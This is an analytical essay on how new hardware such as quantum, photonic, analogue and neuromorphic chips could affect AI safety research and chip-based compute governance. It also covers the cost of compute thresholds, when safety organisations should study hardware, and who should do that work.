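Governments could prepare for quantum computers early because cryptographers knew what the machines would break. AI safety organisations are in a weaker position because they still have to work out what they would lose if new hardware arrived without warning. Their research methods might fail if AI systems ran on machines that researchers can't inspect, or if developers began building a different kind of model. AI rules that depend on chips might fail if computation became very cheap or hard to trace.

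### Slow steps and slow loading

Many proposed uses of quantum computers in AI rely on a quadratic speedup, like that of Grover's algorithm. *Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023) tests whether that speedup would be enough in practice. It compares a hypothetical future quantum computer, which has 10,000 logical qubits and takes ten microseconds per operation, with a single conventional chip the size of Nvidia's A100. If built specifically for the task, the conventional chip could do 550 trillion 16-bit multiplications a second, while the quantum computer would do 10,500.

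In a million seconds, or nearly two weeks, the quantum computer could do about 10 billion multiplications. Each takes about 52 billion times as long as on the ordinary chip, so a quadratic speedup makes up for this only if the quantum algorithm evaluates its function at least 52 billion times. Within the two weeks, that allows a fifth of a multiplication per evaluation, which is too little for any function. A cubic speedup would allow 45,800 multiplications per evaluation, and a quartic one 2.8 million.

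Most of the assumptions favour the quantum computer. The comparison leaves out the work of doing additions and moving information between distant qubits, and it uses a single ordinary chip, although AI developers use many thousands. However, it also assumes that the ordinary chip can work on many parts of the function at once, which favours that chip. If every step had to wait for the previous one, the quantum computer could use several thousand operations per evaluation without falling behind. But neural networks consist mostly of large matrix multiplications, which can easily be split into parts and computed at the same time. All three researchers were at Microsoft, which is trying to build quantum computers, so they had no commercial reason to be pessimistic.

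Training a neural network means repeatedly making small adjustments to its weights in response to batches of data. *The Holy Grail of Quantum Artificial Intelligence* (Gabor, Sünkel and colleagues, 2020) uses its title phrase to mean replacing this whole loop with a quantum algorithm. None of the methods it surveyed had done so. In 2023, Hoefler and colleagues listed many current training methods among the likely dead ends for quantum computing.

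Loading data is a separate problem. The imagined quantum computer could read about one gigabit a second, 1/10,000 of the ordinary chip's rate. Suppose a developer trains a model with a trillion weights on 15 trillion tokens of text, with 16 bits for each weight and each token. Reading the text once would take less than three days, which is tolerable. But 10,000 logical qubits can't hold a trillion weights, so the machine would have to read the weights again at every training step. Each reading would take 4.4 hours, so 100,000 steps would take about 50 years.

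Hoefler and colleagues concluded that quantum computers suit large computations on small amounts of data. Bernstein points out in *Big computations on small data* that he had posted the same observation in 2016.

### How Tang removed an exponential speedup

In the best-known case of a lost quantum speedup, the method for loading data also helped ordinary computers. Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash had designed a quantum algorithm for recommending products, and a data structure that could quickly turn customers' preferences into quantum states. The algorithm was exponentially faster than any ordinary method known at the time.

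Tang (2018), in *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems*, showed that the same data structure lets an ordinary computer make recommendations quickly. The computer can pick entries at random from a huge table of customers and products, with a probability proportional to the square of each entry, so it picks the largest entries most often. If customers fall into a few groups with similar tastes, a small sample describes the table well enough to produce a good recommendation. The running time then grows only with the logarithm of the table's size, as in the quantum version.

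The quantum algorithm is still faster than Tang's method, but not exponentially. In Tang's formula, halving the permitted error multiplies the running time by about 4,000, and Tang considered the method impractical to use directly. Its lasting value is in testing other claims of quantum speedup more fairly. If a comparison assumes that a quantum computer can load data quickly, it should also assume that an ordinary computer can sample quickly from the same data.

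Researchers have since found other ways to match quantum models. *Towards Surrogate Based Dequantization of Quantum Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes replacing a quantum model with an ordinary one that favours the same kinds of solution and is easier to train. This already works for some quantum regression and classification methods.

### The strongest recent results

The best recent evidence for quantum machine learning concerns memory instead of speed. Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026), in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, devised a way to feed data into a quantum computer one example at a time. Each example rotates part of the quantum state very slightly, and the machine then discards it. The rotations build up an approximate record of the data. The number of examples needed is roughly

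*NQ*²/ε

where *N* is the size of the problem, *Q* is the number of times the algorithm consults the data, and ε is the permitted error.

A very small quantum computer can provably use this method to classify data or find its main patterns. An ordinary computer with much less memory than the size of the problem can't do the same from the same number of examples, however long it runs. In simulations on film reviews and on gene activity in single cells, the quantum method needed fewer than 60 logical qubits and 10,000 to a million times less memory than ordinary methods.

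Those ratios are less impressive than they sound. A million times 60 is 60 million stored numbers, or about 240 megabytes at four bytes each, and any modern phone has far more memory than that. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary computer with enough memory takes about as long and may be faster in practice. The saving would matter most for data too large to store, such as the full output of a particle collider. Their proofs also cover relatively simple statistical methods, not large neural networks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the memory advantage might extend to recommendation systems, where Tang removed the exponential advantage in speed.

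No quantum computer has run the full method. Markidis (2026), in *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching*, explains that the quantum state has to survive while all the examples stream in, and that the machine has to accept new data during a computation. Current quantum services mostly run programs that users submit in advance. Markidis tried preparing the whole program beforehand, which gives up the proven memory saving, and tested this version on matching DNA sequences. It needed relatively few samples, but its circuits were still too long for existing machines.

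Experiments on real hardware have been further from everyday AI. In *Generative quantum advantage for classical and quantum problems* (2025), Huang, Broughton and colleagues used a 68-qubit processor to learn probability distributions that ordinary computers can't reproduce efficiently, and to learn circuits that speed up physical simulations. Neither task is much like generating text or images. The demonstrations in IBM's *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* (July 2026) also involve sampling and physics.

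The strongest result in the other direction came in November 2026. Turturean (2026), in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, used an unreleased Anthropic model to settle a question that had been open since 2008. Suppose a quantum algorithm reads a string of random bits *T* times and then answers yes or no. For most such strings, an ordinary algorithm can estimate the quantum algorithm's chance of answering yes with at most

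(4*T*)⁸ ε⁻¹⁴ δ⁻⁸

reads, where ε is the permitted error and δ is the share of strings on which the estimate may fail. An exponential saving in reads is therefore possible only if the input has some special structure.

This formula limits what quantum computers can gain, but nobody would use it as a practical method, because for ten quantum reads, with ε and δ both at 10%, it allows about 7 × 10³⁴ ordinary reads. Swayne (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, also notes that the theorem limits reads of the data, not total computing time. The theorem applies to random bits, whereas text and images are full of patterns.

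The theorem doesn't rule out useful quantum machine learning, but supporters now have to identify which pattern in the data a quantum computer would exploit. Shor's algorithm exploits a repeating period, and nobody has found anything comparable in language model training data. Sevilla and Moreno's advice to alignment researchers therefore looks at least as sound as it did in 2019.

### What other chips have achieved

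Photonic, in-memory and neuromorphic chips have all run real AI models, and thermodynamic devices have run small calculations that AI uses. Measured results are much more modest than some companies' projections.

In April 2025 the company Lightmatter published in *Nature* one of the strongest results for photonic computing. Its processor ran standard neural networks for recognising images, processing language and playing video games, with almost the same accuracy as digital arithmetic. It performed 65.5 trillion operations a second on about 80 watts, or 0.8 trillion per watt. Based on Nvidia's ratings, that efficiency roughly matches the A100 chip from 2020 and is well below the 1.4 trillion per watt of the H100 from 2022. Optical components are also much larger than transistors, which limits how many fit on a chip. Lightmatter's commercial work has shifted towards using light to carry data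 between ordinary chips, which would strengthen existing AI data centres instead of replacing them.

IBM reported in 2023 that it had run a speech-recognition network with 45 million weights on five analogue in-memory computing chips. The network was slightly less accurate than the digital version, and each chip sustained up to 12.4 trillion operations per second per watt. At the same density, a model with a trillion weights would need about 110,000 chips. The stored values also drift, and rewriting them is slow, so this kind of memory is better suited to running a finished model than to training one.

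IBM also has one of the best results on a language model, with its brain-inspired digital chip, NorthPole. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* describes the test, which compared 16 NorthPole cards running a three-billion-parameter model with several Nvidia chips. IBM reported that the NorthPole cards produced more than 28,000 tokens a second, and about 73 times as many tokens per unit of energy as the fastest-responding graphics chip.

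The test wasn't quite even, because NorthPole did its calculations with 4-bit numbers, while the graphics chips used 4-bit weights but 16-bit numbers for the signals passing through the network. Graphics chips also become much more efficient when they serve many users at once and each user waits a little longer. Memory is the larger obstacle. Each NorthPole card holds 192 megabytes on the chip, so storing a model with a trillion 4-bit weights would take about 2,600 cards. NorthPole also can't train models.

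Neuromorphic chips, which exchange pulses, have run smaller models. In preliminary results, a language model with 370 million parameters running on Intel's Loihi 2 was up to three times as fast as comparable models on a small graphics processor and used half the energy. The researchers had to choose an unusual model that avoids ordinary matrix multiplication.

Thermodynamic computing is the least developed of the four. Normal Computing built a circuit with eight connected units and used it to draw random samples and invert small matrices. Another company, Extropic, projected in 2025 that its design could generate simple images with about 10,000 times less energy than a graphics chip. That figure comes from an analysis of a planned machine on a very easy task, so it belongs with the company claims. Developers would also have to build their models around random sampling to benefit.

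None of these results involves training a large model. The photonic, in-memory and NorthPole systems also run conventional neural networks, so alignment researchers would have to change very little of their work if these systems arrived. A team that studies a model's internal workings could copy the weights to ordinary chips and continue its work there. It would have to check that the noise in analogue hardware didn't change the model's behaviour, because a digital copy might not reproduce rare errors.

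*Governance at the Edge of Architecture* raises the more serious problem that some neuromorphic chips could keep learning after they leave the factory. Each chip's weights would change in response to its surroundings, so auditors could not freeze a system, repeat an experiment exactly, or assume that two chips from the same batch behave alike. Records of the training data would also be incomplete, because training would never end.

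Hardware that keeps changing a model's weights after release would seriously disrupt current auditing methods. NorthPole, the paper's main example of efficient hardware, doesn't do this. It ran a conventional language model with fixed weights. A developer could also let a model keep learning on ordinary graphics chips, so auditors need a way to test systems that change after release, whichever hardware succeeds.

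### The precedent of graphics chips

Graphics chips changed the course of AI. In 2012 Google reported training a network with a billion connections on 1,000 ordinary machines. A year later, a team from Stanford and Nvidia trained networks of the same size on three machines with graphics chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* attributes the start of the deep learning era (around 2010–2012) to the first use of these chips for training AI.

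*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks, for example, need huge numbers of simple multiplications that can happen at the same time, and graphics chips already did this for video games. The basic ideas behind neural networks were decades old when researchers began running them on these chips. AI methods based on explicit logical rules gained much less from the same hardware.

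A safety organisation that ignored graphics chips would have missed a fall in the price of computing. It might also have gone on studying systems built from explicit rules while the field moved to neural networks, whose behaviour is much harder to read from their code. Such a change in the kind of system being built is the most important way new hardware could make safety research obsolete.

The shift to training neural networks on graphics chips came with some warning. Nvidia released general-purpose programming tools for its chips in 2007, and in 2009 Stanford researchers reported training one kind of neural network up to 70 times faster than on an ordinary processor. That result would probably have met the trigger proposed earlier for AI hardware, a large measured gain on a chip that people can already order. A network trained on two graphics cards won a major image-recognition contest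 by a wide margin three years later, which would have left enough time to hire someone who understood neural networks.

The next such shift may be harder to start. Hooker argues that specialised hardware makes it increasingly hard to pursue ideas that don't suit it. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies this to transformers, the design behind most language models. Chipmakers now optimise for transformers, so alternatives, such as models that generate text by gradually removing noise, have to compete on hardware that suits them less well. A photonic chip that multiplies matrices would suit transformers and mainly make them cheaper. A thermodynamic or pulse-based chip might favour different models, but it would first have to overcome the large investment in current ones.

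*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) advises researchers to develop algorithms for new hardware before it is widely available, partly because this creates a market for the hardware. That is reasonable advice for most computer scientists, but a safety organisation that followed it could speed up the shift it was worried about. The organisation could instead check whether its existing tools would work on models suited to the new chips. Small versions of those models can run on ordinary computers today.

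### What chip-based rules take for granted

A hardware shift could disrupt compute governance more than alignment research. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* identifies four properties that make chips easier to control than data or algorithms. Large AI projects are detectable because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Governments can stop people from getting chips, which is much harder with a file that anyone can copy. They can also measure computing power. Very few companies make the chips, and some production steps depend on a single supplier.

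New hardware could weaken all four. NorthPole and IBM's analogue chip are made on 12- and 14-nanometre processes, several generations behind those of the newest graphics chips. Factories can make them without the extreme-ultraviolet machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies. If chips like these became competitive for training, many more factories could produce them, and controls on the most advanced equipment would be much less effective.

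Measurement would also become harder. California's AI law, SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. An analogue chip multiplies numbers by letting a current flow through a component, which is arguably neither kind of operation. The US export rules of October 2023 had a similar gap. They named neural and in-memory processors as well as graphics chips, but their limits applied to chips with digital processing units. Regulators could fix both definitions fairly easily if somebody noticed the problem before the chips went on sale.

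There is little research on whether a hardware shift would change AI safety work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of ways to build controls into chips, doesn't systematically cover neuromorphic, quantum or optical computing. It describes the governance consequences of quantum and optical hardware as less explored than those of neuromorphic chips.

### What 10²⁶ operations cost

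Cheaper hardware could allow many more organisations to carry out large training runs. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40% of an H100's rated peak, and costs $2 an hour to rent. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would then take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million. Few organisations can spend that much. On hardware 100 times cheaper, the same run would cost about $1.4 million, which many companies and universities could afford.

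*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which specify thresholds. The bans in those four start at levels ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The table gives the cost of reaching each level.

| Operations | Rule that uses this threshold | Cost now | Cost if 100 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Monitoring, in the proposal by Scher and colleagues | $14,000 | $140 |
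| 10²⁴ | Ban, in the same proposal | $1.4 million | $14,000 |
| 10²⁵ | Extra duties under the EU AI Act, and a ban in another proposal | $14 million | $140,000 |
| 10²⁶ | California's definition of a frontier model | $139 million | $1.4 million |
| 10²⁷ | Ban, in two other proposals | $1.4 billion | $14 million |

With cheaper hardware, regulators would have to monitor anyone who could spend $140, which is hardly practical. They could still enforce the higher thresholds in principle, but they would have to do so against far more developers.

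The effect on enforcement also depends on whether chips become cheaper or faster. Finishing 10²⁶ operations in 100 days takes about 29,000 of today's chips, which together draw about 20 megawatts. If new chips were equally fast but cost a hundredth as much, a developer would still need 29,000 of them and a large building. If each chip were 100 times faster for the same price and power, the developer would need only 290 chips and 200 kilowatts, and the project would be much easier to hide. Faster chips would therefore be worse for enforcement, even though the training run costs the same in both cases.

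The proposal by Scher and colleagues also regulates clusters with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. At the speed in the example, 16 chips would need about five years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ operations. Sixteen chips 100 times faster would need 18 days. The rule would still work if regulators knew the speed of the new chips, but not if they only counted chips.

The price of computation also falls without a new kind of hardware. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that AI chips' performance per dollar rises by about 30% a year. At that rate, the price would fall a hundredfold in 17 to 18 years. At 40% a year, it would take just under 14.

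Better algorithms have a larger effect. Researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated in 2024 that the computation language models need to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites their work as a problem for compute thresholds. Together, the two trends would cut the cost of reaching a given level of performance a hundredfold in about three and a half years. A sudden hundredfold improvement in hardware would therefore let developers with small budgets reach that level three or four years sooner, but regulators have to plan for that change anyway.

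The effect on the largest developers could be more dangerous. The $139 million that now buys 10²⁶ operations would buy 10²⁸, so the most advanced models could become much more capable before anyone had studied models of that size. Safety researchers would lose the time they now get from gradual progress. A compute threshold wouldn't help much, because these developers are already above it.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends using computation only as a first filter for deciding which models need closer examination. Cheaper hardware would strengthen the case for this approach. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests that controls on computing power may affect when and to whom dangerous abilities spread more than whether they spread. If so, society would have to use the delay to build defences.

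### How far the analogy with encryption goes

Cryptographers preparing for quantum computers knew from Shor's algorithm exactly which keys an attacker could recover, and they knew what kind of replacement they needed. AI safety researchers can predict only some of the effects of a hardware shift. Cheaper computation would let more people train dangerous models and let leading developers train larger ones, but nobody knows which abilities a hundredfold increase in computation would produce.

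In compute governance, thresholds, export controls and chip counts all rest on stated assumptions about hardware, so it is easy to list the assumptions a new chip would violate. In alignment research, the methods that would stop working depend on the kind of model the hardware favours. If developers keep using transformers, most current methods will still work.

AI safety mostly lacks the kind of ready replacement that cryptography has. A post-quantum algorithm can replace RSA in a web browser without changing what the browser does. No equivalent substitute exists for a training-compute threshold, because the threshold is useful only as a rough guide to a model's abilities. Testing those abilities directly would be better, but it usually happens after training, when the model already exists and could be stolen. NIST was also able to invite experts worldwide to attack its candidate algorithms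 for eight years, while AI safety has no accepted contest that would show that a method of aligning or overseeing AI works on hardware nobody has built.

Some preparations would help whatever the hardware. Tests of what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network, don't depend on the chip that runs it. Regulators could base their strictest rules on these tests and use operation counts only to decide whom to test. They could also define computing power by measured performance on a standard AI task, so that an optical or analogue chip would count the same as a digital chip that performed equally well.

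Defences against the harms themselves depend even less on hardware. Secure software and good screening of synthetic DNA orders reduce the damage from a dangerous model, whether it cost $139 million or $1.4 million to train. These defences are the closest parallel to post-quantum cryptography, because they would also help if cheap computation never arrived and better algorithms spread the same abilities instead.

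Regulators could require developers to keep a readable copy of any system they release, and to retest it if it has learned since the last test. Most of the chips described here could meet that requirement, because developers can read out their weights and load them into a digital model. A system that reasoned inside a quantum computer could not meet it, so its developers would have to design it to return ordinary data at regular intervals.

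## When to do the work and who should do it

An organisation that decides to study hardware still has to choose when to start. If it starts too early, it may prepare for a machine that nobody builds, but waiting too long means the work won't be ready in time. Two researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute worked out the main considerations in 2014 and 2015 for existential risks in general, using advanced AI as their primary example.

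### Which work gains from an early start

Ord, the philosopher whose view of human-made risks Schiffer builds on, explains the case for delay in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He imagines someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. She might later learn that AI was not the greatest risk, that she had chosen the wrong part of the problem, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Ord calls this nearsightedness. People see distant threats less clearly, so an hour of research on a specific threat is usually worth more when the threat is close.

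He also lists kinds of work that are worth more early:

- Course setting means working out whether effort is going in the right direction. A correction made early improves everything that follows.
- Self-improvement means gaining lasting skills or making an organisation run better.
- Growth means attracting people and money. Ord thinks an hour spent on this early could well produce a hundred hours of work later.
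- Serial depth is the number of stages that have to follow one another, like the storeys of a skyscraper. A project with many stages needs an early start because extra workers can't do them all at once.

Ord was least sure about serial depth, because the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most. Post-quantum cryptography is a much better example, because each later round of NIST's eight-year competition depended on the attacks researchers had found in the previous round.

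Ord guessed that specific research done now could be worth less than a tenth as much as if it were done later, while growth or course setting could be worth ten times as much. If both guesses are right, the choice of task can change the value of an hour's work a hundredfold. He had no data for either figure, but the direction seems right for hardware. A 100-hour study of whether photonic chips would change AI safety work at all is course setting, so it is worth doing early. A method for overseeing AI on a particular photonic chip can wait until somebody is close to selling one.

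Growth takes time to produce benefits, and Ord was writing when surveyed experts gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040 or 2050. A group that grows by 20% a year becomes 237 times as large in 30 years, about six times as large in ten, and only 1.7 times as large in three. In July 2026 Ord still thought transformative AI was probably a decade away, according to the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. Building up a small community of hardware specialists could still be worthwhile on that timeline, but it could hardly be worthwhile for anyone who expects transformative AI in three years.

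### Why risks that could come soon get extra weight

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gives a reason to do more specific research early. Nobody knows when a given risk will arrive. If it arrives late, many people will have had time to work on it, but if it arrives soon, only the people working now can help. Extra work tends to achieve less as the total grows, so an hour spent on the early case achieves more. Ord accepted the point in a note at the end of his essay and said the effect could be large.

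Cotton-Barratt turned this into a formula. Let *S* be the case in which AI arrives within 20 years and *L* the case in which it arrives 20 to 70 years from now. The value of a little extra work on *S*, relative to *L*, is

[*p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*)] × [*n*(*S*)/*n*(*L*)] × [*r*(*L*)/*r*(*S*)]

Here *p* is the probability of each case, *n* is how relevant today's work would be to it, and *r* is the total work it will ever receive. The last term comes from assuming that nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of ten. Each doubling of effort then adds roughly the same chance of success, so one more researcher adds a tenth as much to a group of 1,000 as to a group of 100.

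Researchers at the institute gave estimates for the three terms, with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. The product of these medians is 3.3, so work on early AI was about three times as valuable, even though early AI seemed less than a quarter as likely.

That calculation assumes that work done today doesn't attract more work later. Under the opposite assumption, that effort grows exponentially from what people have already done, work on the later case came out about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between. The individual estimates also varied so much that the first formula gives 0.12 with the lowest figure for each term and 153 with the highest. The result is good evidence that an unlikely early risk can deserve serious effort, but not that it deserves three times as much. On the related question of money, Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing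 of spending on AGI safety work* is subtitled "why we should probably be spending more now".

The same formula can compare hardware that might matter by 2031 with hardware expected in the 2040s. Suppose the early machine is a tenth as likely to matter, today's work is 1.5 times as relevant to it, and the late machine will eventually receive ten times as much study. Work on the early machine is then worth 1.5 times as much as work on the late one. If AI models come to do most research, the late machine might receive 1,000 times as much study, and the factor rises to 150. Human work on distant hardware therefore loses most of its value if capable AI arrives first, but work on hardware that could arrive before capable AI does not.

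The formula doesn't put new hardware ahead of present risks, since today's AI models already exist and pose the earliest risk. Among unproven machines, it ranks neutral-atom quantum computers and cheap chips for running AI models above reversible computers.

Cotton-Barratt also gave a reason why people may avoid such work. If a risk has a 1% chance of arriving soon, it very likely won't, and in hindsight the chance will look like zero. Few people want to spend years on something that will probably look like a waste of time. Funders can reduce this problem by paying for short studies instead of whole careers.

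### Does faster AI research favour waiting or hurrying?

The best evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

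METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. METR said that 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* independently found a clear acceleration since 2024, but warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to verify.

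Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the researchers themselves must be working much more than twice as fast. Training compute also drives progress and hasn't sped up, so better algorithms must be arriving two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and computer experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner, which brings her rough estimate to ten times. Informal reports from Anthropic staff put the labour speedup at about 12 times.

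One argument for waiting is that AI may speed up the research. If it made the study of hardware ten times faster, a researcher could do a year's work in about five weeks. But the same models can help people design chips, error-correcting codes and attacks on encryption, which would give safety organisations less warning of advances in hardware.

The two effects don't cancel out, because AI speeds up some steps much more than others. Suppose designing a new chip takes half the development time, and making and testing it takes the other half. If AI makes only the design ten times faster, then by Amdahl's law the whole project is only about 1.8 times faster. A five-year warning shrinks to a little under three years. That is still plenty of time for a study that AI has also sped up, but not enough to replace encryption across working systems, which would take 5 to 10 years even if AI halved the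 time NIST estimates.

Better algorithms don't require new factories, so warning times based on algorithmic progress could shrink much more than those based on hardware. If theorists worked three times as fast, the number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 would halve about every five months instead of every 16, until the theorists ran out of improvements. The weaknesses that AI models found in existing cryptography in 2026 required no new hardware.

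AI agents might change how researchers do hardware foresight. In *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean*, for example, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used agents to turn published estimates of the computing resources needed for quantum attacks into proofs that a computer can check. The agents read the sources, broke each claim into parts, wrote the proofs in the language Lean and repaired them when they failed. The researchers chose the questions and checked that the formal statements matched the original papers.

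For RSA-2048, the final theorem gives 6,190 logical qubits and 8.1 billion Toffoli gates for at least a two-thirds chance of success. The figure of 2.7 billion gates per run comes from Gidney and Ekerå's 2019 design, and the proof allows three runs. Each run fails at most half the time, so all three fail at most one time in eight. For the elliptic curve P-256, the theorem gives 2,330 logical qubits and 126 billion gates. Gershteyn and Alber cite 230 billion gates for what appears to be the same 2017 design. A checked record makes such discrepancies easier to spot.

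The agents confirmed old estimates but didn't lower them. Gidney's 2025 design needs less than a quarter as many logical qubits for RSA-2048, and the proofs leave out error correction. Still, this is skilled work that a safety organisation would once have needed a specialist to check. In the public contest in summer 2026, AI also helped people find attacks that need fewer resources. A gate count is easy to verify, so AI should be good at checking and reducing it. It is much harder to verify whether a start-up will deliver its photonic chip on time, so there is less reason to expect quick help from AI there.

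Organisations can therefore postpone a lot of detailed technical analysis, but not the slow institutional work that follows from it. They should also give more weight to triggers based on algorithms, and check them more often than once a year.

### If AI matches top researchers in 2028, or in 2040

In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his AI forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His main reason is how quickly AI has advanced in mathematics. He thinks solving well-defined problems will be even more useful in AI research than in mathematics, because AI developers care whether a method works and don't need to understand why.

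Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. He gives a 10–20% chance that, over the next three years, AI will improve its own software in a rapid feedback loop without needing more computing power. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives his median date for full automation as 2040. In the same discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance of the feedback loop above 50%. Full automation is a harder milestone than matching the best AI researchers, so Patel and Erdil disagree somewhat less than their dates suggest.

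The difference still matters a great deal for anyone thinking of training a specialist. If training takes two years, roughly what Moreno expected for himself, the specialist would start useful work in late 2028. On Patel's forecast, that would leave at most two years before AI matched the best experts in every field, compared with about 12 on Erdil's median.

| Work | If Patel is right | If full automation comes in 2040 |
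|---|---|---|
| Short study of hardware that could matter by 2030 | Do it now | Do it now |
| Detailed study of hardware expected after 2035 | Leave it to AI | Start with a short study and repeat it every few years |
| Training a new specialist | At most two useful years | About 12 useful years |
| Rules or standards that take a decade | Too slow, so use contracts and existing powers | Start where the threat is already well understood |

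The AI that Patel forecasts would match the best experts in every field, including chip design, so hardware now expected in 2035 could arrive sooner. This is a problem for people who want to wait, because the study would become cheap at about the same time as the hardware became urgent. An organisation would then need people who could commission the study, recognise a bad one and act on the result within weeks. It can train them now without choosing a type of hardware.

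The short study of early hardware is worth doing under both forecasts, so someone who trusts neither can still act. Erdil's own 10–20% is also too high to ignore, so an organisation that follows his median should avoid hardware projects that would be worthless if they took more than three years.

### Who already watches hardware

A safety organisation that wanted to follow hardware would not be starting from nothing. Several kinds of body already do parts of the work:

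| Who | What they follow | What they mostly leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Prices, performance and supply of AI chips | Unproven hardware |
| NIST, the NSA, the NCSC and Germany's information security office | Threats to encryption and its replacement | Effects on AI |
| DARPA, the US defence research agency | Whether quantum companies can deliver | Public explanations of its judgements |
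| ARIA, a UK research funder | New ways to cut the cost of AI computation | The risks if they succeed |
| University and professional groups | Road maps and yearly indicators | Advice on what safety groups should do |

If DARPA begins full testing of one of the quantum computer designs it is reviewing, that would be a better trigger for this work than any company's press release. Its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative is assessing whether anyone can build a quantum computer by 2033 that is worth more than it costs to run. DARPA's reviewers see technical plans that companies don't publish, and in November 2025 the agency moved 11 companies to a second stage of review. Outsiders don't get the details, but they can see for free which companies DARPA takes seriously.

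ARIA's £42 million Scaling Compute programme aims to cut the hardware cost of training large AI models by more than a factor of 1,000. If it achieved a tenth of that, it would produce the hundredfold price cut considered earlier. The programme's staff probably know more about the candidates than any safety group does, but they want the projects to work, so their optimism needs an outside check.

Epoch AI's work is the closest to what a safety organisation needs. In 2023 its researchers, including Erdil, estimated that conventional chips could still become about 200 times more energy-efficient before reaching physical limits. Unproven hardware would have to beat those future chips. MIT published its first *Quantum Index Report* in 2025, and the engineering body IEEE runs a road map that includes devices to succeed today's transistors.

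None of these bodies works mainly on explaining what hardware results mean for AI oversight. Anyone who took on that work could use these bodies' data and would not need a laboratory.

### One or two people out of about 1,100

In a 2025 analysis on the EA Forum, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and about 500 on governance and other non-technical work. One hardware specialist would be 0.09% of that total, and two would be 0.18%. The AI safety field has probably grown since, and the count depends on who qualifies as working on safety, but two people would be less than 0.4% even if the true number were half as large.

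For a single organisation the share is much larger. One specialist is 5% of a staff of 20. That person could instead work on investigations like the METR assessment, which Bot Mutiny reports took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over 11 weeks, or a little more than half a researcher-year. A year of a hardware specialist's time is therefore nearly enough for two such investigations. Most evaluators would do better to carry out the investigations, though it would still be reasonable for the field as a whole to have two people watching hardware.

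### In-house staff, a shared group, reviews or outside experts

In-house specialists know what their organisation does, so they can quickly tell whether a new chip would break one of its methods. They can also respond on the day a trigger fires. But if ten organisations each hired one, they would spend ten researcher-years a year, mostly on reading the same papers. A lone specialist also has nobody nearby to correct mistakes, and may find reasons why the subject deserves more money. In-house staff make the most sense for a government body that oversees chips or keeps long-term secrets.

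A shared group avoids most of the duplication. If 20 organisations split the cost of two people, each would pay for a tenth of a researcher-year. The group could keep a public record of forecasts, maintain the triggers and build contacts at hardware companies. Its weakness is its distance from any one organisation's work, so each member would need to name somebody to read its reports. Moreno's upper figure of 36 hours a year should be enough for that. Organisations would benefit from published reports whether or not they contributed, so a philanthropic funder or a government would probably have to pay.

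The group would also need rules about access and conflicts of interest, because hardware companies hold the best evidence and offer high salaries. METR's work with Anthropic is a useful precedent. METR took no payment beyond free use of the company's models, and it disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from the company. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the team member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access, and disclosure alone doesn't solve that problem.

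Commissioned reviews cost less and don't require a long commitment. Ten 100-hour studies would take about half a researcher-year, and the buyer could choose different experts for photonic chips and quantum computers. Germany's information security office, for example, has for years paid university physicists to assess quantum computers and update the assessment. But reviews go out of date, and somebody has to notice when a new one is needed. The expert may also answer a narrow hardware question well without seeing why it matters to AI safety.

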